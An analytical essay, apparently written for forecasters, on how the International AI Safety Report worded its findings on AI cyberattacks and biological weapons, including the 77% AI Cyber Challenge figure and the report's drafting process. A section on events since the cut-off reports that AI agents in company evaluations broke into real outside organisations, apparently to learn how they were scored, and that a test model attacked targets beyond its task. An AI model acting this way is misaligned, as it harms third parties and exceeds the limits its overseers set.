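The evidence for "cannot" comes from research on long tasks. AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. Their skills were also uneven. One system finished in the top 3% of a capture-the-flag contest for high-school students, then solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

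### The intrusion reported in November 2025

A single case, published shortly before the evidence cut-off, changed the report's conclusion on autonomy. An AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate "80–90% of the effort involved in an intrusion", with people involved only at critical decision points. Bengio and colleagues called the capabilities "semi-autonomous" in the key information box and did not count the case as an end-to-end attack.

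That seems right, because if people make the critical decisions, the AI is not acting alone, however small their share of the work. The edition also doesn't specify whether "effort" means hours, commands or separate tasks, so it is unclear what the percentage measures. The figure comes from the developer, and the edition includes no independent estimate.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why 80–90% automation can still be far from full autonomy. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and the AI completes each without help 90% of the time, independently of the others. If a person fixes the failures, the AI does about nine-tenths of the stages and the person steps in about once per attack. Without that person, the attack succeeds only if the AI completes all ten stages, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. If the AI completes each stage only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 0.8¹⁰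 ≈ 11%.

Raising reliability to 99% per stage would raise unaided success to 90%. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore turn a semi-autonomous tool into an autonomous one fairly quickly, and the last 10–20% may not take as long as the first 80%. An attacker who can try a thousand targets might also accept an 11% success rate.

### The 77% figure

The number from the cyber section that people are most likely to repeat is 77%. It comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025 under DARPA, the US defence research agency. The wording differs from place to place:

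- In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software".
- In the key information box, the same result placed the agent "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams".
- In the body text, "one AI system" found 77% of the vulnerabilities "introduced by the competition organisers".
- In the October 2025 update, "one AI system" found 77% of "synthetic" vulnerabilities and patched 61%.

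The organisers' own account contradicts all four on who found the flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competitors' systems discovered 54 different planted vulnerabilities "in total" and patched 43. Seven teams took part in that final. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting the result as first announced, wrote that the finalists together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). Both percentages match those in the October update. The contest's own AIxCC presentation also lists its figures under "aggregate results".

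So the 77% is a joint score for seven systems, and it is harder to establish what the best one found alone. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest based on the organisers' database and the teams' code, breaks down the points. Teams earned at most two points for each vulnerability they proved existed, and the winner, Team Atlanta, collected 79.6 points that way. It must therefore have proved at least 40 vulnerabilities, some of which may have been genuine flaws that nobody had planted. Its score doesn't support a claim that it found 54.

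The percentage is also out of date. In an editor's note, DARPA explained that the final had contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, not 70. The corrected shares are 54/63, or 86%, found and 43/63, or 68%, patched. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from the health research agency that co-organised the contest, gives 63 as well, while DARPA staff used the old total of 70 in a recorded conversation about the results. The editor's note has no date, so the writers of the 2026 edition may have had no chance to see it. (The corrected page has a slip of its own. In one place it gives 68% as the share of the *identified* vulnerabilities that teams patched, but 43 out of 54 is 80%.)

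The next phrase, "present in real software", is accurate about the software. Zhang and colleagues list 24 open-source projects behind the scored challenges, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. But the organisers had inserted the vulnerabilities counted in the percentage, most of them written by hand and modelled on past flaws. They had little choice, because calculating a percentage requires a known total, and nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a large program contains. The teams also found 18 genuine vulnerabilities, which DARPA counted separately. The contest did not test whether AI can find three-quarters of the flaws in any program, though a reader of the executive summary could easily conclude that it can.

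Two features of the final made the search easier than an attacker's would be. Zhang and colleagues report that 30 of the 63 planted flaws were in recent code changes of 163 to 1,407 lines, which the systems received separately. The systems could also read all the source code. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cautioned that results on source code "do not reliably transfer" to targets whose code the attacker can't see.

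All seven finalists used fuzzers as well as language models. Fuzzers are conventional programs that feed software many unusual inputs until something breaks. Two of the finalists relied on fuzzing to find flaws and gave language models a supporting role.

### A ranking from another contest

The "top 5%" can't come from the AI Cyber Challenge. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second, explained that the rules banned human interaction, so the final had no human teams to outrank. The competition also didn't have 400 teams, since Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants.

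*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest that fits, a capture-the-flag event in March 2025 for which 403 teams registered, nearly all of them human. The best AI team came 20th, and 20/403 is just under 5%. It looks as though someone merged two results from different contests into one sentence about a single agent, an inference based on how closely the numbers match.

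The ranking is less impressive than it sounds. Only 158 of the 403 teams solved anything, and among those the best AI team was in the top 13%. Petrov and Volkov had also chosen puzzles that an AI system could work on locally, without probing another machine, and set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half. But four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, so the contest was too easy to distinguish between them.

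A few days later they ran a harder test, at an annual contest with more than 8,000 human teams. About two-thirds of the challenges required interaction with an outside machine. The best AI agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges and came 859th, which put it in roughly the top 10% of registered teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge. This second result is the better guide for a question about attacks on real systems.

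An accurate version of the sentence in the key information box would describe two separate contests. In one, seven AI systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted in open-source software. In the other, the best AI team finished in the top 5% of 403 registered teams. Both results are notable, but no single agent achieved both. A question about what the edition *states* may still have to be resolved using the uncorrected sentence.

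### Why 77% is not a fall from 79%

The January 2025 edition has a similar number. In a chart of progress on cyber tests, Bengio reported that OpenAI's o1 had autonomously detected 79% of vulnerabilities "on" the AI Cyber Challenge, compared with 21% for the earlier GPT-4o. A reader comparing the 79% with the 77% could conclude that AI had made no progress in a year.

The two figures measure different things. The 79% is one general-purpose model's score in a researchers' test. The 77% is the combined score of seven purpose-built systems, each with its own mixture of models and conventional tools, in a contest final. The flaws can't have been the same either, because the January 2025 edition was complete eight months before that final.

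The 79% was not a contest result. DARPA (2024) reported that all the competing systems together found 22 planted vulnerabilities in the August 2024 semifinal. The AIxCC presentation gives the total planted as 59, so they found 37%. A single model could hardly have found 79% of the same set when 42 teams together found 37%, unless the test was much easier or covered only a small part of the material.

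The better figures for judging a trend are 37% at the semifinal and 86% at the final, but they are not directly comparable. For the final, the organisers used different projects and flaws, changed the rules and gave teams far more resources, with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credits each. The rise in patching from 25% to 68% is particularly hard to interpret. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw existed before it could get credit for a patch, and Zhang and colleagues note that the organisers dropped this requirement for the final.

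The scores are also a limited measure of skill. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reliability explained most of the gap between the teams. One system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same vulnerability, then ran out of memory and stopped working. The performance of two others declined, probably because a single large project filled their disks. Better engineering might have raised the total without any improvement in the underlying models.

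### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The AI Cyber Challenge was a contest for defenders, in which a patch earned three to six points and proof of a vulnerability earned one or two. The 2026 edition used a result from the contest as the main figure in its section on cyberattacks. This is reasonable, because finding a flaw is the first step towards either fixing or exploiting it. That overlap is a large part of why the International AI Safety Report has never said whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

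In January 2025, Bengio wrote that AI's ultimate impact on the balance between attackers and defenders "remains unclear". He said it would favour attackers if AI automates tasks needed for attack but not the corresponding defences, or if attackers get the best AI and some defenders don't. Hospitals are an example of the second problem because they have little money for security and many old systems. Defenders can also be slow to act on flaws they know about. After programmers fixed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, many systems stayed exposed for weeks because administrators had not installed the fix.

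The October 2025 update gives one argument that favors attackers and one that favors defenders. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find them all. But most attacks take several steps, and each gives the defender a chance to notice. Bengio and colleagues also reported that the time available to deal with a newly disclosed vulnerability had shrunk to days in some cases. They concluded that it was "currently unclear" how the balance between attackers and defenders would develop.

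In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the executive summary that whether attackers or defenders will benefit more "remains uncertain". They thought the outcome would depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards. One obstacle for defenders is the lack of standard quality checks for AI security tools. Without these checks, a power company, for example, may be reluctant to install the tools, while attackers can use whatever works.

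There is evidence that AI also helps defenders. The contest systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, while rewards for reporting a single bug can range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that DARPA had set aside a further $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems to find and fix flaws in critical software. This doesn't settle whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, because patches have to be installed before they protect anyone.

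The writers will probably conclude again in the next edition that it is unclear whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. They reached that conclusion three times while the evidence on both sides grew, and it is hard to think of a study that would settle the question. About 90% seems reasonable for a question on whether they will again name neither side in the next full edition.

### What has happened since the cut-off

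The conclusion on autonomy is now the most outdated. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of real outside organisations during the companies' own cyber evaluations. In OpenAI's July case, a large group of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic attributed its cases to misconfigured tests.

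The UK AI Security Institute has reported worrying behaviour in simulation. In September 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release OpenAI model attacked targets outside its assigned task in more than a quarter of runs, without being asked to. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards.

The institute's result is not one of the end-to-end attacks that the 2026 edition described as unreported, because the edition refers to attacks "in the real world". The break-ins are harder to classify. The targets were real, but the companies were running tests, and no criminal or state had directed the agents at the victims. The break-ins therefore do not count if the edition means attacks by a malicious actor, which is the natural reading in a chapter on "risks from malicious use".

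The sentence doesn't mention a malicious actor, though. On a literal reading, an AI system only has to carry out every stage of a real attack without human intervention, and the Hugging Face case is at least a strong candidate. The resolver would have to check the incident reports for human help at any stage. A question writer can avoid the dispute by stating whether an attack counts if nobody intended it.

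"Cannot yet execute them autonomously" was a defensible summary in December 2025. As of October 2026, it is a poor guide to what AI agents can do, although it remains in the latest edition.

### The three answers side by side

| Question | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do attackers use AI? | "beginning to use"; "growing but currently limited risks" | "actively using AI models" | "strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI" | Much firmer |
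| Can AI attack alone? | "have not yet autonomously executed real-world intrusions" | "significant weaknesses" in carrying out full attack sequences | "cannot yet execute them autonomously", with one semi-autonomous case | Slightly less reassuring |
| Who gains more? | "remains unclear" | "currently unclear" | "remains uncertain" | None |

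## How the drafting process shapes the wording

A sentence may change between two editions because the evidence changed or only because someone edited the wording. Many people saw the passages quoted above before publication. Forecasters can better judge how much of a change reflects new evidence if they know which of these people could alter the text and who made the final decisions about it.

### Who can change a sentence

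For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described a process with four steps:

1. A writing team of more than 30 people drafts the sections. Two lead writers and three chapter leads guide the team under the chair.
2. Outside specialists read the early drafts.
3. A combined draft goes to three groups of reviewers: the panel of nominees from governments and international organisations, a group of senior advisers who are leading researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society.
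4. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate".

The last step matters most because it means no reviewer can insist on a change. The 2026 contributor page states that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The equivalent page of the January 2025 edition has no such sentence. Nobody has publicly explained the addition, though some governments may have wanted more distance from the text.

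The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the fullest account of who decides, setting out rules for the interim report and the first full edition. The chair had the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". The panel was to meet at least twice. If its members could not agree, the chair would decide, and a member who still objected to the near-final version could ask for a note of dissent in a footnote or appendix. The UK government (2025) confirmed that the January 2025 edition had followed these rules.

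The government also intended to review the rules before any later report, so the right to a dissenting footnote may not have applied in 2026. Neither edition has a dissenting footnote in its section on biological and chemical risks. Perhaps all the panel members accepted the wording, or some had doubts but didn't think a public objection was worthwhile.

AI companies also review the drafts. The industry reviewers listed in the 2026 edition include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and that edition's main sentence on biological weapons is about those companies' decisions on safeguards. OpenAI is not on the January 2025 list, even though its tests of o1 supplied most of that edition's new biological evidence. Company reviewers can correct mistakes about their own models, but they can also ask for kinder wording, and nothing public shows whether they did.

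### In what sense it is a consensus text

When the UK government announced the rules, it said they drew on best practice in similar bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. The comparison is useful mainly because the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report differ in who approves the wording.

Government delegates to the IPCC approve the summary for policymakers line by line, in a meeting with the scientists who drafted it. They work by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence until it accepts the wording. The scientists can resist changes that contradict the underlying chapters, which the governments accept as a whole without negotiating each line.

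Governments meet to agree on the sentences in an IPCC summary. The International AI Safety Report has no such meeting, and its writers and chair decide what to keep after hearing objections. China and France each nominated someone who only had a chance to comment, so it would be wrong to say that either country "agreed" that AI can lower expertise barriers to biological weapons.

The disclaimers also count against reading the report as anyone's official position. The January 2025 disclaimer says the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any of the 96 individual contributors or of any supporting government. The 2026 disclaimer more sensibly says that it "does not *necessarily* represent" those views (emphasis added), which allows for contributors who agree with it. Both add that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report.

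The contributors seem to agree that the report fairly summarises the evidence, including the disputes about it, which they can do without sharing one another's estimates of the danger. The UK government similarly presented the interim report in 2024 as highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". In January 2025, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and Bengio described scientific consensus on the risks as "still being forged". A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that contributors "differ on some points".

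Accepting the same sentence is a weaker kind of consensus than reaching the same verdict, but it still has value. If people who expect disaster and people who expect very little harm both accept a sentence, it has survived criticism from both sides. However, such sentences often don't quite answer a forecaster's question.

### Sentences that both sides can accept

The disagreement is wide. In the key findings of January 2025, Bengio wrote that some experts thought risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks were decades away, while others thought AI could cause harm on the scale of whole societies within a few years. Five kinds of sentence make it possible for both groups to put their names to one text:

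- The writers can report what a company did. In January 2025, "one AI company increased its assessment of biological risk". A sceptic can accept this and still think that the company overreacted.
- They can say that something cannot be ruled out. In the 2026 edition, Anthropic "could not rule out" that further testing would show Claude Opus 4 to be past a dangerous threshold. Almost nobody can object to that, since it only describes the limits of a test.
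- They can pair a finding with a caveat. The 2026 edition calls the virus that researchers generated with AI a first of its kind, then adds that it "infects bacteria rather than humans". One reader will remember the first half and another the second.
- They can attribute a claim to "some experts". In the 2026 biology section, some experts argue that the remaining barriers "still pose significant challenges for novices". In the next subsection, some experts argue that AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier than internet access alone does".
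- They can name an evidence gap. For one type of cyber threat, "it is unclear whether AI systems enabled substantial attacks" beyond the attackers' own level of skill.

None of these is evasive in itself, and when the evidence is divided, a sentence that hid the division would be worse. But each kind limits which questions can be resolved. "Some experts" could mean three people or three hundred, so it can't settle what most experts think. A report of a company's decision settles only whether the company made it. A named gap can settle whether the writers thought something was unknown, which is useful, though people rarely ask about it.

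Another problem is that caveats are the first thing cut when someone shortens a passage. In the body of the 2026 cyber section, Bengio and colleagues warned that most evaluations test isolated skills rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. In its press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report mentioned that an AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major contest, but left out the warning. A reader of the press release would probably think AI was more capable of hacking than a reader of the section would, even if both texts contained no factual errors.

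### Why the wording changed between editions

I think new evidence explains most of the changes between 2025 and 2026. The experts finished the 2025 text in December 2024, so it could not have included three companies' 2025 safeguards or the intrusion that a developer reported in November 2025.

Evidence on cyber skills had also grown. On the day of the October 2025 update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) published *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece for general readers. It described a study in which models had to write working exploits that reproduced known flaws in real software. The best models' success rate on the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. GPT-4.1 found 7 confirmed new flaws and GPT-5 found 22. These results justified firmer wording in the text.

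New evidence doesn't explain which accurate claim became the headline, though. The 2026 edition still says that AI can lower expertise barriers, and the writers could have used that as the headline again, but someone chose to lead with the companies' decisions instead.

The change of lead writers between editions may have affected the wording. Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the January 2025 edition, with Sören Mindermann as scientific lead. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 edition, while Privitera and Mindermann advised the chair during planning and later became consultants. There was more continuity among the other writers. By a count of the names on the two contributor pages, 13 of the 31 in 2026 had been in the 2025 writing group. The pages don't show who wrote which section.

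The new lead writers and the new evidence both arrived in 2025, so it is hard to tell how much each affected the wording. The account of companies that could not rule out a danger first appeared in the October update, after both the change of writers and the companies' decisions. But the phrase "rule out" was already in the January 2025 edition, so it did not originate with the new writers.

The 2026 edition dropped whole subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks", but this narrower scope explains less about the wording than one might expect. Going by the two tables of contents, the cuts gave no extra room to biology or cyber. The cyber section takes up seven pages in both editions, and the biology section shrank from nine to seven. The focus on the frontier of AI may have made frontier companies' decisions seem a more suitable headline, but that is a guess, and those decisions would have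 been important news under the old scope too.

Classified and withheld data limit what either edition can report. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks was confidential. The 2026 edition notes that relevant data is often classified and that developers withhold some test results because they are sensitive. Because this limit applied in both years, it can't easily explain a change between the editions unless the amount of hidden evidence also changed, which outsiders can't check. Secrecy helps explain why "uncertain" and "unclear" appear in both editions, since research that might settle these questions may never reach the writers in a form they can cite.

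### The missing United States

The most visible change in the panel that advises Bengio is the departure of the United States. The January 2025 edition lists Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce among the nominees. A list of the panel updated on 4 July 2025 names Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. The 2026 edition names no US nominee.

When the report was published, Bengio said that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It was unclear whether US officials objected to the content or were retreating from international agreements. The second explanation is plausible, because the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision.

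If a government leaves the IPCC, it loses its veto, and the others can agree on wording that it would have blocked. Members of the AI panel have no veto, so the US departure did not remove one. US officials had already commented on earlier drafts, and their suggestions may have survived in the final text. The departure could have affected the wording in either direction or not at all. Showing that it made the 2026 edition more alarming would require identifying a sentence that the US nominee had opposed, and none is publicly known.

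Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) also replaced their nominees between the January and July 2025 lists, while Australia and the Philippines had yet to name new ones. Including the United States, six of the 33 seats changed in about six months.

The 2026 edition refers to panel nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". Bengio's website lists 29 nations plus the UN, the OECD and the EU, for a total of 32. A question asking whether more than 30 countries nominated someone therefore resolves no, because the "over 30" includes the three organisations.

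### Checking a sentence against its source

A simple way to look for the effect of drafting is to check whether a sentence in the report is weaker than the source it cites, equally strong or stronger. Most sentences should be weaker than their sources if reviewers routinely soften the text, and stronger if the writers exaggerate. This comparison is fairly easy in parts of the 2026 edition, which quotes some of its sources next to its own conclusions.

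One example is the 2026 headline on biology, which uses the phrase "could not rule out". A box in the body text quotes OpenAI's reasons for its safeguards, a "precautionary approach" and a lack of "definitive evidence". OpenAI's position was that it had shown neither that its models were dangerous nor that they were safe. The headline includes only the lack of proof that they were safe.

I think this sentence is as accurate as its source but has a stronger effect. Bengio and the same colleagues had kept both halves in the October opinion piece, writing that the companies could neither prove that their models were dangerous nor rule it out. The longer version would have fitted in the key developments, so lack of space is a weak excuse for shortening it.

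The other case is the cyber table that separates attackers' use of AI from its effect. For phishing, one of the quoted company sources says that the rise in attacks "may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI". Bengio and colleagues made a clearly stronger claim, that AI is "very likely" to have contributed, because phishing is well within AI's abilities and several sources report attackers using AI for it. These are good reasons to think that AI played some part, but they don't show how large a part. The cyber section doesn't give a probability for "very likely", which in IPCC reports means at least 90%.

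Two rows further down, the table's summary is instead softer than its source. A company reported that one attacker had "relied heavily" on its model, Claude, to build malware. The summary is that there are "indications that AI systems can meaningfully assist attackers", which describes what AI can do rather than what the company reported had happened. The caution is defensible because one attacker's use of AI doesn't establish a trend.

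A single table contains one sentence that is stronger than its source and another that is softer, so the drafting process does not always shift the wording in the same direction. The summary containing the 77% figure, discussed above, also ended up stronger than its source, probably through compression and a mix-up.

A handful of cases can't establish a general tendency, especially when the person doing the check picked them. A better test would be to draw cited sentences at random until 20 are found that don't match their sources. If the drafting process were equally likely to make a sentence softer or stronger than its source, the chance that 15 or more of the 20 would be softer is about 2%, so that result would be decent evidence that the process tends to soften claims. Finding 12 softer sentences wouldn't be enough, because 12 or more would turn up by luck about a quarter of the time.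 Ideally, two people would rate the sentences separately, since "softer" is partly a matter of judgment.

### What the drafts would show

Even a clear result would not show who was responsible for the sentence's wording. The same text could be published because a writer chose cautious words from the start, a panel member asked for them, or a company objected to blunter ones.

The IPCC publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished, so readers can often trace how a sentence changed. No comparable record is known for the International AI Safety Report. Its contributor pages list the reviewers but not the changes they asked for. Without the drafts and comments, outsiders can't tell whether the panel softened the biology headline, what the United States objected to (if anything), or at what stage the text began to treat two hacking contests as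 one.

The closest available substitute for a draft is the October 2025 opinion piece, because the chair and both lead writers published it on the same day as the update. They wrote that models with advanced scientific capabilities "could *now* assist in developing biological weapons", while the body of the update says that AI systems "could *soon* assist users" to do so (emphasis added in both).

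The same people described the same evidence in both texts, and the more formal one was milder by one important word. This is consistent with review making the wording more cautious, but opinion pieces are usually punchier than reports regardless of review. The update's summary line, that AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological threats, was also bolder than either sentence, so if reviewers were removing strong claims, they missed the most prominent one. I would treat the contrast as weak evidence that review softened the body text, and as a reason not to resolve a question about the update from what its writers published elsewhere.

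### Whether scientific panels understate risk

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in climate science. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed cases in which assessments had predicted less change than later occurred, and suggested that scientific norms are the cause. Scientists value restraint, and a false alarm can damage their credibility more than a warning that turns out too mild.

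This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, because scientists had no agreed way to calculate them. The IPCC stated the omission openly, but many readers remember a range and forget what it excludes. The AI report has a similar difficulty with dangers that nobody has been able to test.

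There are good reasons not to treat this as a rule. The same 2007 assessment overstated a risk when it claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim the IPCC later withdrew. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 older projections of global temperature with what happened. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers had allowed for differences between the assumed and actual drivers of warming, such as emissions. The study covered climate models rather than panels, so it is only indirect evidence, but it does count against the idea that climate scientists underestimate everything. Brysse and colleagues themselves acknowledged that overprediction happens, though they found it less often.

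The norms of restraint presumably carry over to the AI report, because many of its contributors are academics. Pressure from governments is probably weaker than in the IPCC, because delegates don't have to approve each line. Climate scientists can eventually compare their projections with measured temperatures, but there is no agreed measure of how close a novice is to making a biological weapon. It may therefore take much longer to find out which way the AI report errs, if it errs consistently.

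A sceptic can object that "could not rule out" gives prominence to a danger that no test has demonstrated, and that much of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products. A more worried reader can object that the report's conclusions depend on published evidence about risks that governments and companies have reasons to keep secret. Both objections seem right to me, the first about the 2026 headline on biology and the second about the many passages that end in "unclear".

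The report's own writers complain that a yearly report can't keep up with the field. Delay is the easiest to check of the ways the report might understate risk, because a reader only has to compare the evidence cut-off with today's date. The 2026 report said that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and delay alone was enough to make that sentence too reassuring by the following summer, even without any softening by reviewers.

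## Which statement should decide: the first, the latest or the chair's

Between May 2024 and February 2026, the International AI Safety Report series gave several answers to nearly the same question about biological weapons. A question writer who names the series as the resolution source therefore has to specify which text counts. Suppose a question opened on 1 March 2025, closed on 31 March 2026 and asked, "Does the International AI Safety Report state that AI gives people uplift in developing biological weapons?" The answer depends on the resolution rule:

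- If the first statement in the series counts, the answer is no. The interim report had found no significant improvement over the internet, and forecasters could have looked that up before the question opened.
- If the first statement after the opening date counts, the answer is yes, because the summary line of the October 2025 update described AI as "uplifting" biological threats.
- If the latest statement counts, the resolver has to choose between two passages of the 2026 edition, one calling the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed" and one reporting "substantially more" help than the internet gives.
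- If the chair's summary counts, the resolver has to find one, and no document has that name.

### The first statement

Under a first-statement rule, the resolver uses the earliest text in the series that answers the question and was published after the question opened. Later texts can't change the result. The rule has to include the opening date, because otherwise "first" could mean first in the series, and forecasters would be predicting a text they can already read.

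The best argument for this rule is that it makes the result final, so nobody can put off an unwelcome one by waiting for a more favorable text. Forecasters learn their scores while they still remember their reasoning, and winners on a market get their money.

Early statements are also sometimes more accurate. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues correctly called the vulnerabilities behind the 77% figure "synthetic", so a first-statement rule would have kept the misleading wording of the 2026 executive summary from affecting how a question about that contest was resolved.

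But if the answer is final, mistakes can't be corrected. The October line about "uplifting" threats made a stronger claim than the body text beneath it, and the sample question would have settled on that line permanently. A view can also go out of date. Suppose a question about autonomous cyberattacks opened in December 2025 and was due to close at the end of 2027. It would have settled as no in February 2026, based on the words "cannot yet execute them autonomously". Neither the attack on Hugging Face that July nor a third edition of the report could change that answer.

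A defender of the rule can fairly reply that the question was only about what the next text would contain, provided the question's title makes this clear. If the title is "Can AI carry out cyberattacks alone?", most people who see the result will take it as a fact about AI.

### What markets in economic data do

Markets on economic statistics routinely settle on the first figure. In July 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. A month later it cut the estimate to 14,000, and in September it changed the figure to a loss of 13,000. A contract on whether the June gain would exceed 100,000 would have paid out on yes if it settled on the first release, and the later revisions would not have changed that.

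Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, has contract terms under which revisions made after expiry don't count. The US Treasury follows a similar practice with far larger sums. If statisticians revise a published consumer price index, the Treasury still uses the original figure to calculate payments on its inflation-linked bonds.

This works because everyone knows in advance which agency will publish the number and on what day. The first figure also matters to traders, even if it turns out to be wrong, because share and bond prices react to it within seconds. If every revision reopened old contracts, nobody could close their accounts.

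The practice in economic markets is a reason to ignore later corrections to a named edition, but not to ignore later editions. The September figure for June was a new estimate of the same month. The 2026 edition describes AI a year after December 2024, so it is more like the next month's jobs figure than a revision of the last one. The equivalent of a revision would be a correction to a published edition, such as a rewrite of the sentence about the 77%.

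A jobs report also has only one headline figure on the day of release, but an edition of the International AI Safety Report has several layers, all published at once, so "first" doesn't identify a single sentence.

### The latest statement

Under a latest-statement rule, the resolver uses the most recent text in the series that came out by the closing date and assesses the matter being forecast.

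Using the latest statement takes account of the most evidence. The 2026 edition could draw on almost a year of findings that were unavailable to the previous edition, including Anthropic's uplift trial and the largely automated intrusion. Someone who wants to know what experts think about AI today has little reason to prefer an older text. This rule also allows the report team to correct its errors before the question closes.

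The main drawback is that the answer depends on the closing date. The question "Has the series reported a real intrusion in which AI did most of the work?" resolves no if it closes on 31 January 2026 and yes if it closes on 28 February. The only relevant event between those dates was the report's publication, since the developer had disclosed the intrusion the previous November.

If the latest statement decides, forecasters have to predict when the team will publish as well as what it will conclude. Suppose the current text implies no, a third edition has a 60% chance of appearing before the question closes, and such an edition would have a 70% chance of implying yes. The right forecast is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. A forecaster who knows AI well but doesn't know the summit dates could easily say 70%.

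### When a later text passes over the subject

The latest text may not address the question. For example, the November 2025 update does not discuss criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, so the resolver has to decide whether the earlier conclusion still applies.

An earlier conclusion should stand if a later update doesn't mention it, because an omission is usually weak evidence that the writers have changed their minds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they have abandoned the conclusion. An update on another subject would probably leave it out either way, say 90% of the time if they had abandoned it and 95% of the time if they hadn't. The omission therefore leaves the probability at about 10%.

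Silence in a full edition with a section on the subject is more informative. If the writers would omit an abandoned conclusion 80% of the time and one they still hold 20% of the time, the probability of abandonment rises from 10% to 31%, since 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31. These numbers are invented, but even when the two rates differ fairly widely, the writers are still more likely to have cut the sentence for length or emphasis than to have abandoned the conclusion.

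A later report may also say less about a subject because its scope is narrower. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the work of others, including a United Nations panel. Privacy lost its own section as a result, but this doesn't mean the writers stopped believing in privacy risks. Biology and cyber kept their sections, so for these subjects narrower scope is mostly a problem in the shorter updates.

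The definition above requires a text that *assesses* the matter, so a passing mention does not count as the latest statement. Otherwise, the November 2025 update's background sentence on what companies "could not rule out" would override October's fuller account.

But an old conclusion shouldn't decide questions indefinitely. If the series stopped tomorrow, "cannot yet execute them autonomously" would still be its latest statement in 2030. A question writer can set an age limit, for instance by voiding the question if the most recent relevant text is more than 18 months old at closing.

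### The chair's summary

Under a rule based on the chair's summary, the resolver would use Bengio's own statement of the report's conclusions. One advantage is that a short statement by one person should have fewer parts that could contradict one another. Bengio also has ultimate responsibility for the report, and he can respond to news that arrives after the experts finish writing, as he did in January 2025.

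The trouble is that nobody has published a document called the chair's summary. Even the closest candidate has two names. In the January 2025 edition, the heading is "Chair's note", while the footnotes that direct readers to it call it the "Chair's update". The main candidates differ in who wrote them and what they cover:

| Candidate | Whose words | On biology and cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's note, January 2025 | Bengio's | "no information to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks" from o3 |
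| Chair's forewords, January 2025 and February 2026 | Bengio's | No finding on either |
| Opinion piece, October 2025 | Bengio and both lead writers | Models "could now assist in developing biological weapons"; the effect on the balance between attackers and defenders is "unclear" |
| Press releases | Press offices, with quotations from Bengio and others | Selected findings, reworded |
| Executive summary, both full editions | The whole writing team | The main conclusions |

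The chair's note is short and has a single author, but it is only about o3. Bengio wrote that the model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach. He thought the results could have "profound implications" for AI risks, and added that the same capabilities could help protect against malicious use. The note doesn't summarise the evidence on biological or cyber attacks, so a resolver who used it for the question "Does AI help novices make biological weapons?" would have to void the question.

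The note is better used as a qualification of the main text. The edition marks several statements, including the key findings on current capabilities and on the pace of progress, with a dagger that refers readers to the note. The key finding on hacking and biological attacks has no dagger, although the note applies to it too, so someone who went straight to it could miss the update.

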